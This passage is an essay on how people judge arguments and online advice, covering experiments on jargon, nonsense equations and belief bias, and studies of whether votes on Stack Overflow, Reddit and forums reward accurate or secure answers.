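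Trick questions weaken the link between confidence and accuracy. In a well-known one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball, and the task is to find the price of the ball. The answer is 5 cents. In one study that Trouche and colleagues cite, people who gave the tempting answer of 10 cents were more than 80% confident on average.

Readers believe a source less once they learn that it is unreliable. In some of the repetition experiments, researchers gave participants a rule about sources, for example that every statement in a female voice was false. Ye and colleagues found that participants then rated repeated statements from the unreliable source well below new ones (g = −0.73, from 16 results). Telling participants after the first session which statements had been false lowered ratings at least as much (g = −1.12, from seven results). A confident commenter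 presumably also loses influence, but only among readers who see the refutation and remember it when the claim comes up again.

### Irrelevant neuroscience, jargon and a nonsense equation

In 2008 the psychologist Deena Weisberg and four colleagues tested whether irrelevant neuroscience makes a bad explanation more satisfying. Each of 18 psychological findings came with a good or a bad explanation, with or without the neuroscience (as described in Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues, 2024, *Replicating the ‘seductive allure of neuroscience explanations’ effect in a classroom experiment*).

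One finding was the "curse of knowledge": people who know a fact overestimate how many others know it. The good explanation was that people have trouble switching to someone else's point of view and project their own knowledge onto others. The bad one was that people make more mistakes when judging what others know, which only restates the finding. The extra sentence was a claim that brain scans linked the curse to frontal lobe circuitry involved in self-knowledge.

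All the groups in Weisberg's study preferred good explanations to bad ones. Adding irrelevant neuroscience raised the ratings of bad explanations among the 81 novices and the 22 students on a neuroscience course, but not among the 48 experts. The experts found good explanations less satisfying when they contained the neuroscience.

The effect has held up, but it is modest. Bennett and McLaughlin (2023), in *Neuroscience Explanations Really Do Satisfy (NERDS)*, combined 60 experiments with 13,088 participants and found an average effect of g = 0.25, with some signs of publication bias. Results varied so much that a new experiment could plausibly produce an effect anywhere from −0.22 to 0.72. The effect was stronger when participants rated their satisfaction or understanding than when they rated how convincing the text was or acted as jurors. So some of the experiments probably overstate how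 much neuroscience changes what people believe.

Pictures of brains appear to persuade readers less than words do. Michael, Newman and colleagues (2013), in *On the (non)persuasive power of a brain image*, failed to build on a well-known finding that such pictures make an article more credible. They then ran ten replications with nearly 2,000 people and found that the pictures had little or no effect.

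Väth and colleagues repeated the Weisberg experiment online with 430 people, from school leavers to professors of neuroscience. On a scale from −3 to +3, good explanations averaged 0.89 and bad ones 0.20, a small gap given that the bad ones explained nothing. Adding neuroscience to an explanation raised its ratings mainly among people with less expertise. Experts were no better than anyone else at telling good explanations from bad ones, and a few rated bad ones +2 or +3.

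Over 15 years of lectures, the same team also had 887 biology and biochemistry students rate the curse-of-knowledge example. Adding neuroscience made the good explanation less popular and did not make the bad one more popular. This pattern became stable only after about 400 students had taken part, which is a reason for caution about results from groups as small as Weisberg's 22.

In *How laypeople evaluate scientific explanations containing jargon*, Cruz and Lombrozo (2025) tested one possible reason why technical language can make explanations more satisfying, using nine preregistered experiments with 6,698 people. One question was why some candy gives off light when crushed. A circular explanation said that crushing candy can result in visible light. Another version added that "charged leptons collide" and release electromagnetic waves. Jargon raised satisfaction with circular explanations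 from about 2.8 to 3.5 points. Adding it had no effect on satisfaction with explanations that already set out every step, and replacing plain words in those explanations with jargon lowered satisfaction.

Cruz and Lombrozo concluded that people notice the gap in a circular explanation but assume the jargon fills it. Jargon also made the source of a complete explanation seem more expert, but it didn't make people more satisfied with the explanation, so an impression of expertise can't fully explain why jargon makes circular explanations more satisfying. Even made-up terms such as "dryholysis", which participants couldn't have understood, had this effect, including in an experiment where the explanations looked like social media posts. When Cruz and Lombrozo asked people to write their own explanation of the phenomenon, their satisfaction with the jargon version fell, presumably because the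 attempt showed them that they still couldn't explain it.

Mathematics can have a similar effect on people with advanced degrees. Eriksson (2012), in *The nonsense math effect*, asked 200 people with postgraduate degrees to rate two research abstracts from 0 to 100, one about food sharing among foragers and the other about the job prospects of former prisoners. Eriksson chose one of the two at random and added a sentence with an equation from an unrelated paper on reaction times. None of the equation's symbols corresponded to anything in the abstract.

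The equation added 4.7 points on average, less than a quarter of a standard deviation. People with degrees in humanities or social science gave the abstract with the equation 6.6 points more, and people from other fields such as education gave it 13.9 more. People with degrees in mathematics, science or technology gave it 1.3 points less, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The equation swayed the most experienced readers, who had read over 100 research reports, at least as much as those who had read 10 to 100. This was a single experiment with two abstracts, and it didn't test whether mathematical training itself caused the differences between fields.

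### Prior belief and the quality of arguments

Readers also tend to rate an argument more highly when they already agree with its conclusion, which psychologists call *belief bias*. In *Inconsistent Arguments are Perceived as Better Than Appeals to Authority*, Deans-Browne, Băitanu and colleagues (2024) asked 152 Americans how strongly they believed eight political claims, then had them rate one 75-word argument about each. Some arguments gave good evidence, some had a point for the opposite side in the middle, and the rest relied on the endorsement of a politician, celebrity or organization.

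On a six-point scale, good arguments scored 0.79 points above inconsistent ones and 1.45 above appeals to authority. Readers who most strongly believed a conclusion rated arguments for it 1.95 points higher than readers who most strongly disbelieved it. That gap is larger than the penalty for either flaw, but it compares the two ends of the belief scale. Two people who leaned slightly in opposite directions would differ by only about 0.65 points, which is less than either penalty. Strong believers also marked down the flawed arguments about as much as everyone else did.

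Some belief bias is reasonable, because people with good grounds for rejecting a conclusion can suspect a mistake in the argument before they find it. The bias is harder to defend when people only have to decide whether a reason supports a claim.

In *Belief in the Claim of an Argument Increases Perceived Argument Soundness*, Wolfe and Kurby (2016) asked students to judge whether arguments were sound. One argument said that television violence causes real violence because children who watch it often comment on the shows. The reason may be true, but it is irrelevant to the claim. The 40 students in the first experiment held firm views on television violence and spanking, and each judged arguments on both sides of both topics.

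Wolfe and Kurby then calculated d′ and c for each group. Students were more willing to accept arguments for conclusions they believed, whether or not the reasons were relevant, so their c was lower for those arguments, but their d′ was no higher or lower. A second experiment with 118 students gave the same result, and students with no strong opinion were no better at spotting irrelevant reasons.

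Students were consistently poor at telling arguments with relevant reasons from those with irrelevant ones. For arguments that television violence causes real violence, d′, the measure of this ability, averaged 0.45 in the first experiment. A student with that d′ and no bias towards either response would accept 59% of the arguments with relevant reasons and 41% of those with irrelevant ones.

Training may improve how well readers judge arguments. *How to evaluate an argument like a scientist* (Jarrett, 2016) describes a study in which Sarah von der Mühlen and colleagues compared 20 first-year psychology students with 20 doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers in the same subject. Everyone judged the arguments in two texts about smoking and addiction. The scientists were right about 80% of the time and the first-year students about 70%. The gap was wider for weak arguments, where the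 scientists caught nearly 80% and the first-year students 60%.

If the texts contained equal numbers of strong and weak arguments, both groups accepted about 80% of the strong ones, but the students accepted 40% of the weak ones and the scientists only about 20%. This gives a d′ of 1.1 for the students and 1.7 for the scientists.

The researchers also recorded how people reached their judgments. Scientists looked for contradictions, circular reasoning and other fallacies more than 40% of the time, and students about 12%. Students relied more on intuition and their existing beliefs. But the samples were small, the topic was close to the scientists' own field, and people who are good at judging arguments may be more likely to become scientists.

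### The case for vigilant readers

The psychologist Hugo Mercier and the cognitive scientist Dan Sperber have a more favorable view of how people handle arguments. *Reasoning and Argumentation* (Mercier, 2025) sets out their theory that human reasoning evolved for exchanging reasons with other people. On this theory, people reason poorly alone because they mostly look for support for what they already believe, but they do much better when considering someone else's argument. In an interview with ProSocial World (2018), Mercier and Sperber say that people are "biased and lazy" when they produce reasons but much more objective and demanding when they evaluate other people's.

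Group experiments support them. In the Wason selection task, people see four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other, showing, for example, A, K, 4 and 7. They must choose which cards to turn over to test the rule that every vowel has an even number on the back. The answer is A and 7, because an odd number with a vowel behind it would break the rule, but many people choose A and 4. Trouche and colleagues cite a 1998 study by Moshman and Geil in which 70% to 80% of people solved the task after discussing it in small groups, compared with 10% to 20% of people from the same population working alone.

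A group might succeed only because the person with the right answer is also the most confident. To test this, Trouche and colleagues collected spoken justifications from people who had answered the bat-and-ball problem and two similar ones, correctly or incorrectly, and printed some of them without expressions of confidence or doubt such as "obviously" or "I guess". The arguments for the right and wrong answers were about equally long. Then 42 students in Paris answered each problem, read one of the justifications and had a chance to change their answer.

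When students with a wrong answer read a correct argument, they switched to the right answer 45% of the time. No student with the right answer switched after reading an argument for a wrong answer.

In the next experiment, 215 people recruited online worked on a puzzle in which Paul is looking at Linda and Linda is looking at Patrick. Paul is married and Patrick is not. Participants had to say whether a married person is looking at an unmarried one. The answer is yes, because if Linda is married, she is looking at Patrick, and if she isn't, Paul is looking at her. Many people say instead that there is no way to tell without knowing whether Linda is married. After reading an argument against their answer, the most confident participants changed their minds as often as the least confident, and hardly anyone switched to a wrong answer.

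Trouche and colleagues then put adults, and later ten-year-olds, into groups to discuss such problems. The member with the right answer nearly always convinced the rest, even when someone else was more confident. Many participants could then solve new problems of the same kind alone, so they had learned from the argument rather than just deferring to the person who made it.

Arguments seem to be necessary for a correct but counterintuitive answer to spread. In *Argumentation and the Diffusion of Counter-Intuitive Beliefs*, Claidière, Trouche and Mercier gave large groups a reasoning problem. The correct answer spread when people could discuss the problem, but spread little or not at all when they could only show each other their answers.

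### When readers can check the steps

These results don't contradict the experiments on jargon and repetition, because only here could readers check the steps themselves. Someone who reads that the ball costs 5 cents and the bat $1.05 can add the two prices and find the difference between them in seconds. A layperson has no comparable way to check a claim that charged leptons collide in crushed candy.

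Trouche and colleagues deliberately chose such problems because arguments were most likely to matter there. They said their results could show that people are able to judge arguments on content, but not that arguments would outweigh confidence on less clear-cut questions. In the first experiment, the only students who read a wrong argument against their own answer had already solved the problem. Their resistance is impressive, but it is little evidence of how a good wrong argument would affect people who hadn't worked out the answer.

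The same explanation fits the effect of expertise in Eriksson's experiment, where the nonsense equation impressed people in most fields but not those with degrees in mathematics, science or technology. It also explains why jargon added nothing to complete explanations of the candy, since readers could already follow how each step led to the next.

Readers who are able to check an argument can still misjudge it. The Paris students who had wrong answers kept them more than half the time after reading a correct argument. Some of Väth's experts rated a circular explanation highly, although they had the training to see that it was empty. Wolfe and Kurby's students needed no special knowledge to see that children's comments on a show don't make it a cause of violence. They may not have looked hard at arguments whose conclusions they liked, and the task, unlike a sum that doesn't add up, gave them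 no sign when they were wrong.

The canoe puzzle falls between these cases because its arithmetic is easy only for someone who already knows the rule about floating objects. For anyone else, following the bathwater argument step by step feels much like checking it.

### What a comment thread adds

Most of these experiments make people more careful than they would be online, because researchers ask participants to judge an explanation or decide whether a reason supports a claim. People scrolling through a thread get no such instruction. They are more like the passive readers in the repetition studies, who were the most susceptible to illusory truth.

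Laboratory groups also keep talking, whereas many readers of an online thread will have left by the time anyone posts a correction. The person who knows the answer may never see the question, or may see it and say nothing, like the hesitant members of Aramovich and Larson's groups. Mercier says discussion helps when people disagree but share an incentive to get the answer right, and people in a thread often disagree without sharing that incentive.

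Experimenters also control which arguments people see. Trouche and colleagues chose justifications of similar length from ordinary participants, but a popular thread may have hundreds of comments, and readers mostly see those near the top. A wrong argument that reaches the top of such a thread is probably more convincing than one from a student who had just misread the bat-and-ball problem.

In other ways, readers of a thread have more help in judging an argument, because they can look things up, ask the commenter a question or wait for someone to object. Participants in the jargon experiments could not do what the truck owner did with a plastic cup and four quarters.

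## What votes on comments and answers reward

Many sites rank the comments in a thread by score, which is usually upvotes minus downvotes from earlier readers. If correct comments tend to score higher than wrong ones, a reader who can't judge an argument can go by the comment's score instead.

### Security advice on Stack Overflow

Computer security is a good subject for testing whether correct answers score higher, because experts have fairly definite rules about which code is unsafe, and many programmers who need the code don't know those rules. In *How Reliable is the Crowdsourced Knowledge of Security Implementation?* (2019), Fischer, Wang and colleagues applied such rules to answers about Java programming posted on Stack Overflow between 2008 and 2017. They found 25,855 pieces of code that probably used security functions, too many to check by hand, so they kept only code that appeared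 in similar form at least twice. They read and labeled all 8,690 remaining pieces.

The researchers labeled code insecure if it had any fault on a fixed list, such as accepting any server's security certificate, using the outdated cipher DES, or writing the encryption key into the program itself. Code that used security functions and had none of the faults counted as secure. An answer counted as insecure if any of its code did. Most of the code had nothing to do with security. The rest came from 785 secure answers and 644 insecure ones.

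The table compares the two groups on signs that a reader might go by. The percentages follow from the researchers' counts.

| Sign | Secure answers | Insecure answers |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 5 | 14 |
| Average views of the thread | 18,713 | 36,508 |
| Accepted by the person who asked | 38% | 37% |
| Written by a "trusted user" | 17% | 11% |

The score of one of these answers is almost no evidence of whether its code is secure. Insecure answers had a higher average score, but a few very popular answers can pull an average up, and when the researchers compared ranks instead, they found no sign of a difference in scores (p = 0.97). The difference in views was probably not due to chance, but it was small. If you picked one answer from each group at random, the insecure one would be in the more viewed thread only about 55% of the time. Views are also counted for the whole thread, so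 people may have come for a different answer.

Acceptance is no better a sign that an answer is secure. The person who asks a question can mark one answer as accepted, and askers accepted secure and insecure answers at nearly the same rate (a likelihood ratio of 1.02).

Trusted users are people with at least 20,000 reputation points, which they earn mainly from upvotes on their posts. Fischer and colleagues concluded that readers can't rely on reputation, because 71 of the 208 answers from trusted users (34%) were insecure. But 47% of everyone else's answers were insecure, so a trusted user's name was some evidence that an answer was secure, with a likelihood ratio of about 1.6. The ratio may be this low partly because people earn reputation on any topic, so someone who earned 20,000 points by answering questions about screen layout counts as trusted when answering one about encryption.

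The worst results came from answers about SSL and TLS, the protocols that protect connections to websites. Of 505 such answers, 355 were insecure. A program that connects to a server is supposed to check the server's certificate and stop with an error if the check fails. A popular answer was to switch off the check. This removes the error and lets the program connect, but it also lets an attacker pose as the server and read what the program sends.

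Fischer and colleagues think people voted for this code mainly because it was simple and got rid of the error. Those votes may have been honest, since the asker wanted the program to connect and now it did. Voters could see that the program connected, but the security hole produces no message. Askers accepted 13 of the 32 answers in the largest group of similar insecure answers. Only one of the 32 warned readers not to use the code in a real product. Comments under six others mentioned the problem, and the remaining 25 had no warning.

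Experts can overlook security weaknesses too. One user with 27,700 points gave two people nearly the same encryption code, but used a secure mode for one and an insecure mode for the other because each had asked for that mode. The insecure answer didn't mention the weakness.

The comparison has limits, partly because the researchers judged old answers by later knowledge. Of the 17 insecure answers from 2008 and 2009, four used TLS 1.0, which, according to the researchers, nobody had shown to be broken until 2011 or 2012. People who upvoted those answers before then could not have known about the problem, and their votes still counted afterwards. Older answers have also had longer to collect votes. "Secure" means only that the code had none of the listed faults, and the sample left out code that appeared only once. The researchers also did not record how well each answer solved the asker's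 problem, which is probably what many people were voting on.

Fischer, Böttinger and colleagues (2017), in *Stack Overflow Considered Harmful?*, searched 1.3 million Android apps for security code that matched code on Stack Overflow. They found matches in 15.4% of the apps, and 97.9% of those, nearly 200,000 apps, contained at least one insecure piece. A match doesn't prove that the developer copied from Stack Overflow, since the developer and the person who posted the code could have taken it from the same source, but the same faults were in apps that people were installing.

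### How a score builds on itself

Voters can usually see how others have voted. A comment with many early votes often gets many later ones. This could be because voters follow each other or because each new reader notices that the comment is good, and it is hard to tell which from voting records.

*Social Influence Bias*, by Muchnik, Sinan Aral and Sean Taylor, reports an experiment that separated the effect of early votes from the effect of a comment's quality. It ran on a news site where readers rated each other's comments. MIT News reports that the site, which the researchers could not name for legal reasons, worked much like Reddit. Over five months they randomly assigned 101,281 comments to start with a false upvote, a false downvote or no false vote. Because the assignment was random, the comments in each group were equally good on average, so any later difference between the groups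 came from the false votes.

A false upvote made the next person to see a comment 32% more likely to upvote it. The advantage grew as more people voted. These comments' final ratings were 25% higher on average, and they were 30% more likely to reach a very high rating. False downvotes attracted some further downvotes, but they were offset by even more upvotes from people who apparently thought the comment deserved better.

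Some of the extra votes came from people changing their opinion and some from people who otherwise wouldn't have voted. The sociologist Duncan Watts suggested that the difference between upvotes and downvotes might be due to a generally positive mood on this site. False upvotes led to more upvotes under stories about politics, business, and culture and society, but not under stories about economics, IT or general news. So it isn't safe to assume that programmers on Stack Overflow follow each other to the same extent.

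Nobody in this experiment checked whether the comments were true. The false upvotes went to correct and wrong comments alike, so they made scores less informative without favoring either. But real early votes come from a comment's first readers, and if a wrong comment convinces them, their votes give it a lead over any correct comment posted later. On a site that ranks by score, the first wrong answer in the truck owners' thread would have had nearly two hours to collect votes before the right one was posted.

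The 25% boost Muchnik found from a single vote is also fairly small. It would raise an average score from 4 to 5, which couldn't explain why the insecure answers on Stack Overflow averaged 14 and the secure ones 5. But an answer that is first on the page for an hour may get a dozen votes.

Comments might influence voters too. In *LW anchoring experiment*, gwern tested this on LessWrong, a discussion site about reasoning and AI. Whenever gwern or another volunteer published a post, they flipped a coin to decide whether the first comment, which they wrote from a second account, would begin with "Upvoted" or "Downvoted". The comment also gave a stock reason, such as "very interesting" or "not enough math". The second account didn't vote. A month later, gwern recorded the post's score.

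The eight posts with a positive first comment averaged 44 points, and the nine with a negative one averaged 21. But one post in the first group had 120 points, and without it that group's average falls to 33. A difference at least this large would turn up by chance about 11% of the time, or 20% without that post. gwern still took the result as evidence of an effect, because 17 posts are too few to detect anything but an enormous one, but doubted that the statistical assumptions held. This is weak evidence that early reactions matter, and Muchnik's experiment is much stronger evidence.

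gwern's data contain a clearer result about the planted comments themselves. They had almost no content, yet readers treated them very differently. The negative ones ended up at about −6 on average and the positive ones close to zero. gwern concluded that people on the site were hostile to poorly thought-out criticism but not to empty praise.

### Position, length and badges

Stack Exchange, which includes Stack Overflow, is a network of question-and-answer sites on subjects from mathematics to cooking. In *The Myopia of Crowds*, Burghardt, Alsina and colleagues (2016) analyzed 23 million votes from 250 of its communities. They reconstructed what the page looked like just before each vote, then fitted a statistical model to see which features of an answer best predicted that it would get the vote.

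The two strongest predictors were the answer's position on the page and its share of the words in all the answers. Total length didn't help an answer and may have hurt it slightly, so taking up more of the screen than the other answers seems to matter more than length itself. The author's reputation, the number of links and readability made little difference.

Position and word share mattered more as the number of answers grew from two towards 20. People may stop comparing answers carefully when there are too many to read, or questions with many answers may attract voters who arrive late and don't look closely. Either way, the crowd's judgment is probably worse on popular questions, where the most people rely on it.

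People were also more likely to vote for an answer after the asker had accepted it, although the answer itself hadn't changed. They took the asker's choice as a sign of quality, but askers relied on position and word share even more than voters did, perhaps because someone who has to ask a question is poorly placed to judge the answers.

Careful voting could also produce these patterns. Earlier voters ranked the top answer first, possibly with good reason, and an answer that fills most of the page may be the most thorough. Burghardt and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't completely separate voters' use of position and length as shortcuts from the effect of answer quality.

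In *Quantifying Voter Biases in Online Platforms*, Dev, Karahalios and Sundaram (2019) tried to separate the effect of an answer's quality on votes from the effects of its author's reputation, its position and its early votes. They used instrumental variables, a method from economics that relies on something that changes how an answer appears to voters without changing how good it is. For reputation, they used the popularity of the questions the author had previously answered. Two equally good authors can end up with different badges because one happened to answer questions that more people viewed. For position and early votes, they used how quickly the answer arrived compared with the others.

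The effect of a gold badge on an answer's votes was 1.6 to 2.2 times as large with this method as in an ordinary regression, and the effect of being first on the page was up to 1.9 times as large. But the ordinary regression overstated the influence of early votes by a factor of about two, presumably because some later voters were recognizing the same good answers rather than following earlier voters. So early votes carry some information about quality, even though they also distort later votes.

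These estimates rely on assumptions, including that the speed of an answer is independent of its quality. That may not hold, because an expert may answer both sooner and better than a beginner. Dev and colleagues adjusted for this using each answerer's reputation, which they admit is an imperfect measure of expertise.

Dev and colleagues cite research by Maria Glenski and others, who found that most Reddit users hadn't read the articles they voted on. Glenski's team also built a game in which players chose between two images from Reddit without seeing the scores. Across 400 pairs, Reddit's scores were poor predictors of which image people preferred. Images aren't correct or incorrect, so the game didn't test whether scores track truth, but it suggests that scores are a noisy measure even of what people like.

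An upvote may mean that the voter agrees, is grateful or enjoyed a joke, so some sites now have a separate vote for agreement.

### Where the better claims score higher

Other evidence on the quality of online advice is more encouraging. In 2015, eight British doctors and nine people without medical training assessed 25 discussions of HIV, diabetes and chickenpox on Reddit, the parenting site Mumsnet and the health site Patient. They rated each discussion for accuracy, completeness, good sense, usefulness and whether it would lead a reader to act appropriately. Total scores could range from 5 (best) to 25 (worst). Of 78 complete assessments, 63 scored 15 or less, and only three scored above 20. Assessors thought the information was somewhat or very inaccurate in 11 cases, and in three cases they feared that a reader might endanger their health.

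In one Mumsnet discussion, a parent asked whether a five-month-old was too young to be deliberately exposed to chickenpox. The replies disagreed, but several advised against it, and the parent concluded that the best age to catch the disease was between two and six. One doctor gave the thread a score of 23, close to the worst possible total, and another gave it 10. On Reddit, a parent posted a photo of a child's spots and got answers that four of seven assessors considered inaccurate. Some replies also advised seeing a doctor, which the parent did.

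Readers of a whole thread may therefore get better advice than its worst comment would suggest. But the study was small, and the organizers chose the threads, skipping any with fewer than two replies. The assessors gave overall impressions of each thread without checking individual claims. Nobody compared the ratings with votes, so the results show that forums can contain decent advice but don't show whether voting selects it.

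*Dr Reddit?* (Attinger, Gan and colleagues, 2026), a more recent audit, did make that comparison. It collected a month of posts and comments from r/IVF, a Reddit community for people having fertility treatment, and focused on add-ons, which are optional extras such as acupuncture, growth hormone or genetic tests on embryos. Clinics often charge extra for add-ons, and most have no good evidence that they raise the chance of a live birth. Two researchers independently checked 250 claims against Cochrane reviews (systematic summaries of medical trials) and similar sources.

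Of the 161 claims that an add-on helped, 111 (69%) had no good evidence behind them or contradicted it. Claims that an add-on didn't help or might do harm were much more reliable, with the evidence at least partly supporting 77 of 89 (87%). Hardly anyone gave a source for either kind of claim.

The votes leaned the right way. Claims with full or partial support averaged 5.6 net upvotes, compared with 2.9 for the rest. The typical gap was smaller than that, with medians of 3 and 2. Scores didn't rise steadily with accuracy either:

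| How the claim compared with the evidence | Number of claims | Average net upvotes |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | 70 | 5.0 |
| Partly supported | 57 | 6.4 |
| Unsubstantiated | 89 | 2.8 |
| Contradicted | 34 | 3.2 |

Attinger and colleagues reported these averages without testing whether the differences could be due to chance. Voters also may not have been responding to accuracy itself. Skeptical claims were accurate far more often than hopeful ones, so people who just liked skepticism would have produced much the same result. Still, a community without medical credentials gave more votes to the accurate claims, which Stack Overflow's voters failed to do with security answers.

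Readers who relied on the votes on this forum would still see a lot of bad advice. The 250 claims made up only an eighth of the relevant statements. Most of the others were personal stories, but 347 were recommendations, of which 81% encouraged using an add-on and 5% advised against it.

Votes also favored true claims in Reddit's political discussions. In *Engagement with fact-checked posts on Reddit*, Bond and Garrett (2023) studied posts from 2016 to 2018 that linked to a news story and got a reply linking to PolitiFact, Snopes or the Washington Post Fact Checker. They classed each post as true, mixed or false according to the fact-checker's verdict. True posts had an average score of 3,510 and false ones 1,770. True posts also got more comments, about 930 on average compared with 580, and people discussed them for longer. By contrast, an earlier study of Twitter found that false stories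 spread faster and further than true ones.

Reddit users may have recognized the false stories and voted accordingly, or they may have followed the fact-check that appeared under every one of these posts. Bond and Garrett also found posts that linked to the same stories but had no fact-check underneath. Among those, true stories averaged 61 comments and false ones 87, a difference that could easily be chance.

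The timing of the comments fits the idea that fact-checks caused the difference. Discussion of false posts sped up until it was about as fast as discussion of true ones, then slowed more sharply once somebody posted a fact-check. The fact-check usually came about an hour after a false post and nearly two hours after a true one. But the timing of votes isn't available, so the cause could run the other way. People may be more likely to fact-check posts that are already popular, or to fact-check in communities that welcome it.

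The sample is also unusual because it contains only stories doubtful enough for somebody to look up and clear enough for a fact-checker to settle. Some of the fact-checks were probably about a remark in the post rather than the news story. The replies scored higher on average when they confirmed a claim (42) than when they refuted one (27), perhaps because fewer people read the threads about false claims.

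### Advice that readers can try

Whether voters recognize accurate claims may depend partly on the subject. *Do It Yourself Content and the Wisdom of the Crowds* (Amico-Korby, Harrell and Danks, 2025) describes a puzzle about YouTube. The most popular videos about baking, playing the guitar or unblocking a sink usually come from people who know what they are doing, but popular videos about vaccines or climate change often don't. The puzzle is why viewers are better at finding competent plumbers than competent virologists, when the site lets almost anyone post on any of these subjects and its rankings depend heavily on what viewers watch and like.

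The philosophers answer that individual viewers don't have to identify an expert. Someone who follows a recipe and gets a good cake likes the video or watches another by the same cook, while someone whose cake collapses doesn't come back. Each viewer has seen only a few of the videos and may misjudge some of them, but the site combines millions of these reactions, and the best cooks rank highest. As in Condorcet's theorem, this works only if individual judgments are better than chance.

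To check a claim, the philosophers argue, people have to know what evidence is relevant, be able to judge it and get it soon enough. Everyone knows that a cake should taste good, and can taste it the same afternoon. Even someone who knows no meteorology can compare yesterday's forecast with today's weather, much as Goldman's novices can check an expert's track record. With climate change, many people don't know what to look at. The American senator James Inhofe once brought a snowball into the Senate as evidence against global warming, which confuses the weather in one city with the climate of the planet. Other people know to look at the frequency of storms but can't judge it from their own experience. People would also have to wait 50 years to check a forecast for the next 50 years.

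When people can't check the result, they tend to judge the presentation. Amico-Korby and colleagues cite a study in which Sam Wineburg and Sarah McGrew asked historians and Stanford undergraduates to assess unfamiliar websites. They could search the rest of the web, but most stayed on the page, reading the text and looking for signs of professionalism such as citations. Only two of the ten historians did the task well. In a larger survey, 3,466 high school students investigated a website that claimed to report factually on climate science, and 96% never discovered its ties to the fossil fuel industry. Some trusted it because its address ended in ".org".

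The account is plausible, but the evidence on do-it-yourself videos is thin. Researchers have graded medical videos on YouTube and often found that the better ones didn't get more likes or views, but Amico-Korby and colleagues know of no comparable study of do-it-yourself videos. They suggest that readers search for a subject of their choice and see for themselves that the popular creators are experts. This is a weak test, because a reader who knows nothing about plumbing would judge the plumbers by the same signs as everyone else.

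The Stack Overflow results also show that being able to try advice isn't always enough. Programming advice is especially easy to try, because a programmer can paste in the code and see within a minute whether it works. That probably weeds out a lot of bad answers. But running the code only tests whether the program connects, not whether the connection is secure, and neither an answer's score nor its acceptance helped identify secure code.

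On the fertility forum, people could try the advice but couldn't tell what it had done. Among those who reported using an add-on and how their treatment turned out, 64% described a success, compared with 66% of the much smaller number who reported going without one. People with good news may be more inclined to post, so these figures can't be taken as real success rates. But success stories were about as common, proportionally, without the add-ons, so "I took this and it worked" is very little evidence that the add-on helped. Unlike a baker, who can change one ingredient and try again the next day, a patient gets only a few attempts, each of which can succeed or fail for reasons unrelated to the add-on.

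Popular advice about household repairs could have the same weakness as the insecure code. Someone who follows a video on wiring a lamp can see at once whether it lights up, but may not find out for years that the wire is too thin for the current. To test this fairly, electricians could grade the most popular wiring videos for safety without seeing how many likes each one has.

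## Reported cases and the cost of correcting them

Some arguments have faults that are obvious to people who work in the field but that almost everyone else would miss. In the same way, an electrician who knows how much current a wire has to carry would notice that it is too thin.

### The bridge that nobody moves

Luu's essay on programmers who explain other people's fields discusses the top, accepted answer to a Stack Exchange question. The answer argues that software projects are harder to predict than bridges, roughly like this:

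1. Programmers have to deal with constant changes to what they are building.
2. No one moves the end of a bridge halfway through building it.
3. Bridges use such well-tried materials and methods that a Roman engineer would recognize most of what happens on a modern site.
4. So engineers can predict how their projects will go, and programmers can't.

Programmers know the first premise from experience. The next two match what anyone can see, since a bridge stays where it is and looks much like older bridges. The conclusion also appeals to programmers whose projects run late, because it gives them an excuse.

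The consultant Hillel Wayne (2024) interviewed 17 people who had worked professionally in both software and a traditional branch of engineering. In *We Are Not Special*, Wayne reports that six engineers laughed at the idea that software is less predictable. Another interviewee had started work on a bridge's foundations, then found that the soil froze in a way that would make it liquefy too much in an earthquake. "I had to move a bridge," a civil engineer who wasn't one of the 17 told Wayne.

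So premise 2 is false. Premise 3 may be true, but it doesn't support the conclusion, because someone can recognize what happens on a building site without being able to plan it. Luu's example is the soft ground of the Vancouver delta, where builders may leave a pile of sand on a site before they start. The sand's weight compresses the ground so that it won't sink unevenly under the building. A Roman engineer would recognize the sand but wouldn't know how to work out how much to use or how long to leave it. The first known application of mechanics to soil dates from 1773.

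Even modern engineers know what is underground only where they have drilled, so they can miss an old creek bed that runs between the holes. Luu says such surprises are a common cause of delays, but has never heard anyone at a party mention them.

The conclusion may still be partly right. Luu grants that requirements could change more often in software on average, but guesses that projects within a field differ at least as much as the fields do. Neither Luu nor Wayne counted how often requirements change. Wayne did find real differences between the fields. Programmers can change something and test it in seconds, while several engineers could put a price on every change. Wayne also found that software is more predictable, since a sorting function sorts every time, but a resistor sold as 5,600 ohms may have anywhere from 5,320 to 5,880.

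To explain why people don't notice such gaps in their knowledge, Luu also cites research showing that they overrate their understanding of how complicated things work more than they overrate their knowledge of facts or procedures. When Rebecca Lawson asked 94 people to draw a working bicycle, 60 made at least one error so serious that the drawing didn't resemble a bicycle. Upvoting an answer about bridges doesn't expose gaps in understanding the way drawing a bicycle does.

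### Corrections that come only sometimes

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah has described a similar problem on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site about how to do the most good. Perhaps once or twice a month, Shah sees a fairly highly upvoted post whose reasoning is basically wrong, and whose author probably knew enough to notice the error. Sometimes Shah explains the error in a comment, and in at least some cases the post's score then started to fall, which suggests that the voters hadn't seen the error.

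If Shah corrected every badly reasoned post, readers could trust a high score on a post without a correction. But each correction takes a fair amount of work, so some posts don't get one. Suppose 20 of 100 highly rated posts are badly reasoned, and someone corrects half of them. Of the 90 posts without a correction, 10 are still badly reasoned. A reader who sees a high score and no correction should be about 89% confident in the reasoning, up from 80%. That helps, but readers can't tell whether someone checked a post and found it sound or nobody checked it.

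These are one person's judgments, and Shah didn't track the votes carefully. Shah also thought someone else would probably have made the same points about the weakest examples, but not about the others.

A LessWrong commenter described the same thing from the writer's side. They could be "actually wrong" and still collect upvotes if they had done some research and showed it, for example with links. The commenter took the votes as encouragement to put in effort, which would be harmless. But someone replied that visible effort may also make a writer look right, and that people may upvote links without following them. Later readers see only the score, so they can't tell why people upvoted.

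### Practice in winning arguments

People who argue a lot can also mislead themselves. *The hazards of arguing against bad takes*, a 2026 essay, begins with someone who had been making the same case for ten years. This person told the essay's author to give up, because dozens of opponents had failed to find a flaw. The author realized that those opponents had indeed failed, and that they would have failed even if the claim were false.

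According to the essay, this happens because most opponents have thought about the subject much less than the arguer, so they raise the same few objections, and the arguer learns a reply to each. Eventually the arguer has what the essay calls a dialogue tree, a stock of prepared answers like a chess player's openings. Few opponents get past these answers, and the arguer takes this as proof of being right.

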